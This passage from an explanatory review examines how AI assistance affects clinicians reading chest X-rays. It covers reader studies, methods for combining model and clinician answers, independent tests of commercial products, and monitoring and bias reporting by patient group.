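Inexperienced readers also gain most from good advice. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 18 readers look for pneumothorax in 125 X-rays, first alone and a month later with a commercial product that detects ten abnormalities. AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.84 for junior radiographers and from 0.91 to 0.93 for certified radiologists. Everyone read unaided first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Readers were less accurate on X-rays from portable machines.

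The product alone scored 0.965, higher than any group that used it. A hospital can't conclude from this that its staff should simply accept the product's answers, because they would then accept the biased ones too. Experienced clinicians can also benefit from AI advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. For chest X-rays generally, EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues in which the main benefit was speed.

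Li and colleagues also had their three radiologists label the 26 findings a second time with help from BiasCareVL. For each radiologist, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups narrowed by about two to four points, to between 8.5 and 10.8. One radiologist's accuracy on lung lesions, a rare finding, rose by 64.3%. Whether that means percentage points or relative improvement, the radiologist must have been wrong on at least 39% of the images before. Since lesions were rare, nearly all of those errors must have been lesions marked on images labeled as having none. The radiologist probably learned from BiasCareVL how the dataset uses the term.

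### Dividing the work between model and clinician

Software can also divide cases between the model and the clinician, relying on the clinician where the model is weak. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, a 2023 study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, found that physicians were more accurate than the model on X-rays where the model's confidence was low, and the model was more accurate where physicians were unsure. Having the model read first and defer to physicians when its confidence was low worked better than either alone. But Jabbour and colleagues note that such results are usually calculated from separate readings, on the assumption that clinicians behave as usual when a model defers to them, which their own experiment contradicts.

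Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurMD*, combine the two answers separately for each finding. If $h_c$ is the clinician's answer for finding $c$ (0 or 1) and $p_c$ the model's probability, the combined score is

$$s_c=w_c\,h_c+(1-w_c)\,p_c$$

and the system reports the finding if $s_c$ exceeds a threshold $\theta_c$. A small network for each finding sets the weight $w_c$ from the image and the two answers, then adjusts it using a table of the findings that clinicians tend to miss or confuse. The thresholds are those that gave the fewest wrong answers on validation data.

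If the clinician's answer has a weight of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, that answer always stands. If the threshold is 0.3, a "yes" still stands, but the model overturns a "no" when its predicted probability exceeds 0.75. The published formula keeps each weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the clinician and the model always have some weight.

The chest X-ray test covered four findings in 4,375 NIH images and used existing readings by 22 radiologists. The radiologists got 7.1% of the labels wrong, the model 8.3% and the combination 6.1%. The combination made about one fewer error per 26 X-rays than the radiologists alone. The radiologists detected roughly 42% of fractures, 62% of nodules or masses, 71% of pneumothoraces and 83% of lung opacities. The paper doesn't give the combined system's accuracy for each finding or any results by patient group.

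There were almost exactly three readings per image, and a consensus of three radiologists set the correct answers. If that consensus came from the same readings, the radiologists' scores are too high. CentaurMD was also tested on heart tracings read by cardiologists and on retinal images with simulated experts who were right 90% of the time.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes PecMan, a system designed to reduce gaps between patient groups. It has a separate classifier for each group, such as men and women. A gating network gives each classifier and the clinician a weight, which the system rounds to 0 or 1, and another network combines the answers from those with a weight of 1. The system doesn't need to know the patient's group, and engineers can set the minimum share of work the classifiers do.

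The researchers averaged AUROC over all divisions of work between clinician and model, from clinician only to model only. They then calculated a second version with a penalty for gaps between groups.

| Data and groups | Plain network: average, points lost to penalty | PecMan: average, points lost to penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs, men and women | 91.3, 0.9 | 97.6, 0.4 |
| Mammograms, up to 55 and over 55 | 88.3, 4.0 | 92.9, 3.2 |
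| MIMIC-CXR, white and non-white | 90.5, 0.2 | 93.0, 0.8 |

PecMan had the higher average on all three datasets, but on MIMIC-CXR the penalty lowered its score more than the plain network's. PecMan therefore seems to have improved overall accuracy there while widening the racial gap. On CheXpert, the plain network's published score is higher after the penalty than before it, which can't be right. Both chest X-ray tests reduced the labels to "no finding" or "any finding", so they provide no results for individual diseases.

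All the clinicians in these tests were simulated by randomly changing some of the datasets' labels. For chest X-rays, they agreed with 95% of the labels in every patient group, so they had no group bias. Even a radiologist who made no mistakes would probably not reach 95% agreement on MIMIC-CXR. About 40% of the images in this test are labelled "no finding", and the audit of MIMIC-CXR reports found 36% of such labels to be wrong, which would limit agreement to about 86%. Random errors also make cooperation look easier than it is, because real clinicians and models tend to miss the same faint signs.

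### Independent tests of commercial products

The newest large comparison, by Maiter and colleagues in *Radiology*, tested seven products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients. Of these patients, 1.4% had lung cancer (Applied Radiation Oncology, *Study Highlights Variability in AI Software for Lung Cancer Detection*, 2026). Sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8% and specificity from 58.9% to 98.4% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The products therefore detected between about 15 and 56 of some 72 cancers, and wrongly flagged between about 80 and 2,100 patients without cancer. Some products detected more cancers than the radiologists' reports had, and others fewer, according to *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection*.

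In some of the errors, a product found the abnormality but mislabelled it. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* shows an X-ray with a classic sign of cancer. Three products found nothing, and another outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment of lung. In another patient, a product labelled lung nodules as infection. A doctor looking at the outlined area might still suspect cancer, but a system that sends only suspected tumours for a CT scan would miss these patients.

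Plesner and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence on co-occurring findings. They tested four products on 2,040 consecutive patients from four Danish hospitals, and two or three chest radiologists set the correct answers. Diagnostic Imaging lists the products, including Annalise Enterprise CXR and ChestEye, which were also in the 2026 comparison. The table gives the range of specificity across the four products.

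| | Normal X-ray or one finding | Four or more findings |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace disease (such as pneumonia) | 85–96% | 27–69% |
| Pneumothorax | 99–100% | 96–99% |
| Pleural effusion | 95–100% | 65–92% |

Among patients who had at least four findings but no airspace disease, the products falsely reported airspace disease in 31% to 73%. The other findings may look like airspace disease, or the products may have learned that it often accompanies them; the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the false alarms affect the sickest patients. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes *Radiology*, that radiologists generally do better than AI when patients vary widely, and that AI should not make diagnoses on its own.

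A patient's medical history can also affect how well a model performs. AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025) describes research suggesting that breast imaging AI products may do worse than published studies indicate, particularly at centres with many women who have had breast-conserving treatment.

### Monitoring after installation and reporting by patient group

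Hospitals often don't know the correct diagnosis when a radiologist signs a report, so they can monitor how often radiologists disagree with diagnostic software more easily than they can monitor accuracy. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects clots in the lung arteries. The radiologists rejected 30% of its alerts at first but 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the alerts and others almost none.

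The falling rejection rate could mean that the radiologists learned when to trust the software, or that they stopped checking it. Mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but it is a very coarse measure of missed clots. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the software's advice, 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both the radiologist and the software. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

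Manufacturers and researchers also check products in use. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI performs well in postmarketing surveillance study* describes how the product that Ho and colleagues used was checked on 2,096 X-rays from seven sites in India, Korea and Thailand. Parkar, Offiah and colleagues (2025) say in *Inequity in imaging*, a statement for the European Society of Radiology, that departments must actively audit AI for bias, but don't explain how.

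Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared two ways to do such an audit, using their own network for detecting enlarged hearts in CheXpert. With recorded patient groups, the false-alarm rate was 11% for Black patients and 6% for white patients, and 8% for patients over 60 and 5% for those under 60. It was 6% to 7% for both sexes and both frontal views. The network also detected more of the enlarged hearts in Black patients (60% against 43%), so it may simply have given Black patients higher scores.

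In the other method, software grouped similar images without using patient records. Accuracy in the 15 groups ranged from 61% to 92%, a wider spread than between the recorded groups. But the software used the network's predictions to form the groups, and the worst one consisted almost entirely of patients the network had flagged. Any such group has a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity near zero, however good the network is. A more useful result is that sensitivity was 39% in one group with many support devices and 15% in another, a difference that the recorded patient and image data did not explain. A radiologist could look through those images for the cause.

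Manufacturers publish little about patient groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US FDA, which found that fewer than 4% reported on race or ethnicity, fewer than 19% on age groups and fewer than 1% on socioeconomic factors. In draft guidance in January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers report performance by patient group, but its guidance is not binding. The EU's AI Act will require the instructions for high-risk systems to state, where appropriate, how well the systems perform for specific groups of people. This requirement will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest.

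Results for each finding within each patient group are rarer still. Li and colleagues report accuracy by finding and by group, but their group results are averages over all 26 findings. CentaurMD's evaluation doesn't separate results by patient group, and PecMan's doesn't separate them by finding. Part of the difficulty is the small number of cases. A hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year and finds a pneumothorax in 1% of them sees 500 cases. A patient group that makes up 5% of those cases contributes 25 a year, so collecting the 100 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity would take four years. By then the manufacturer may well have replaced the software, so hospitals that use the same version would have to pool their cases.
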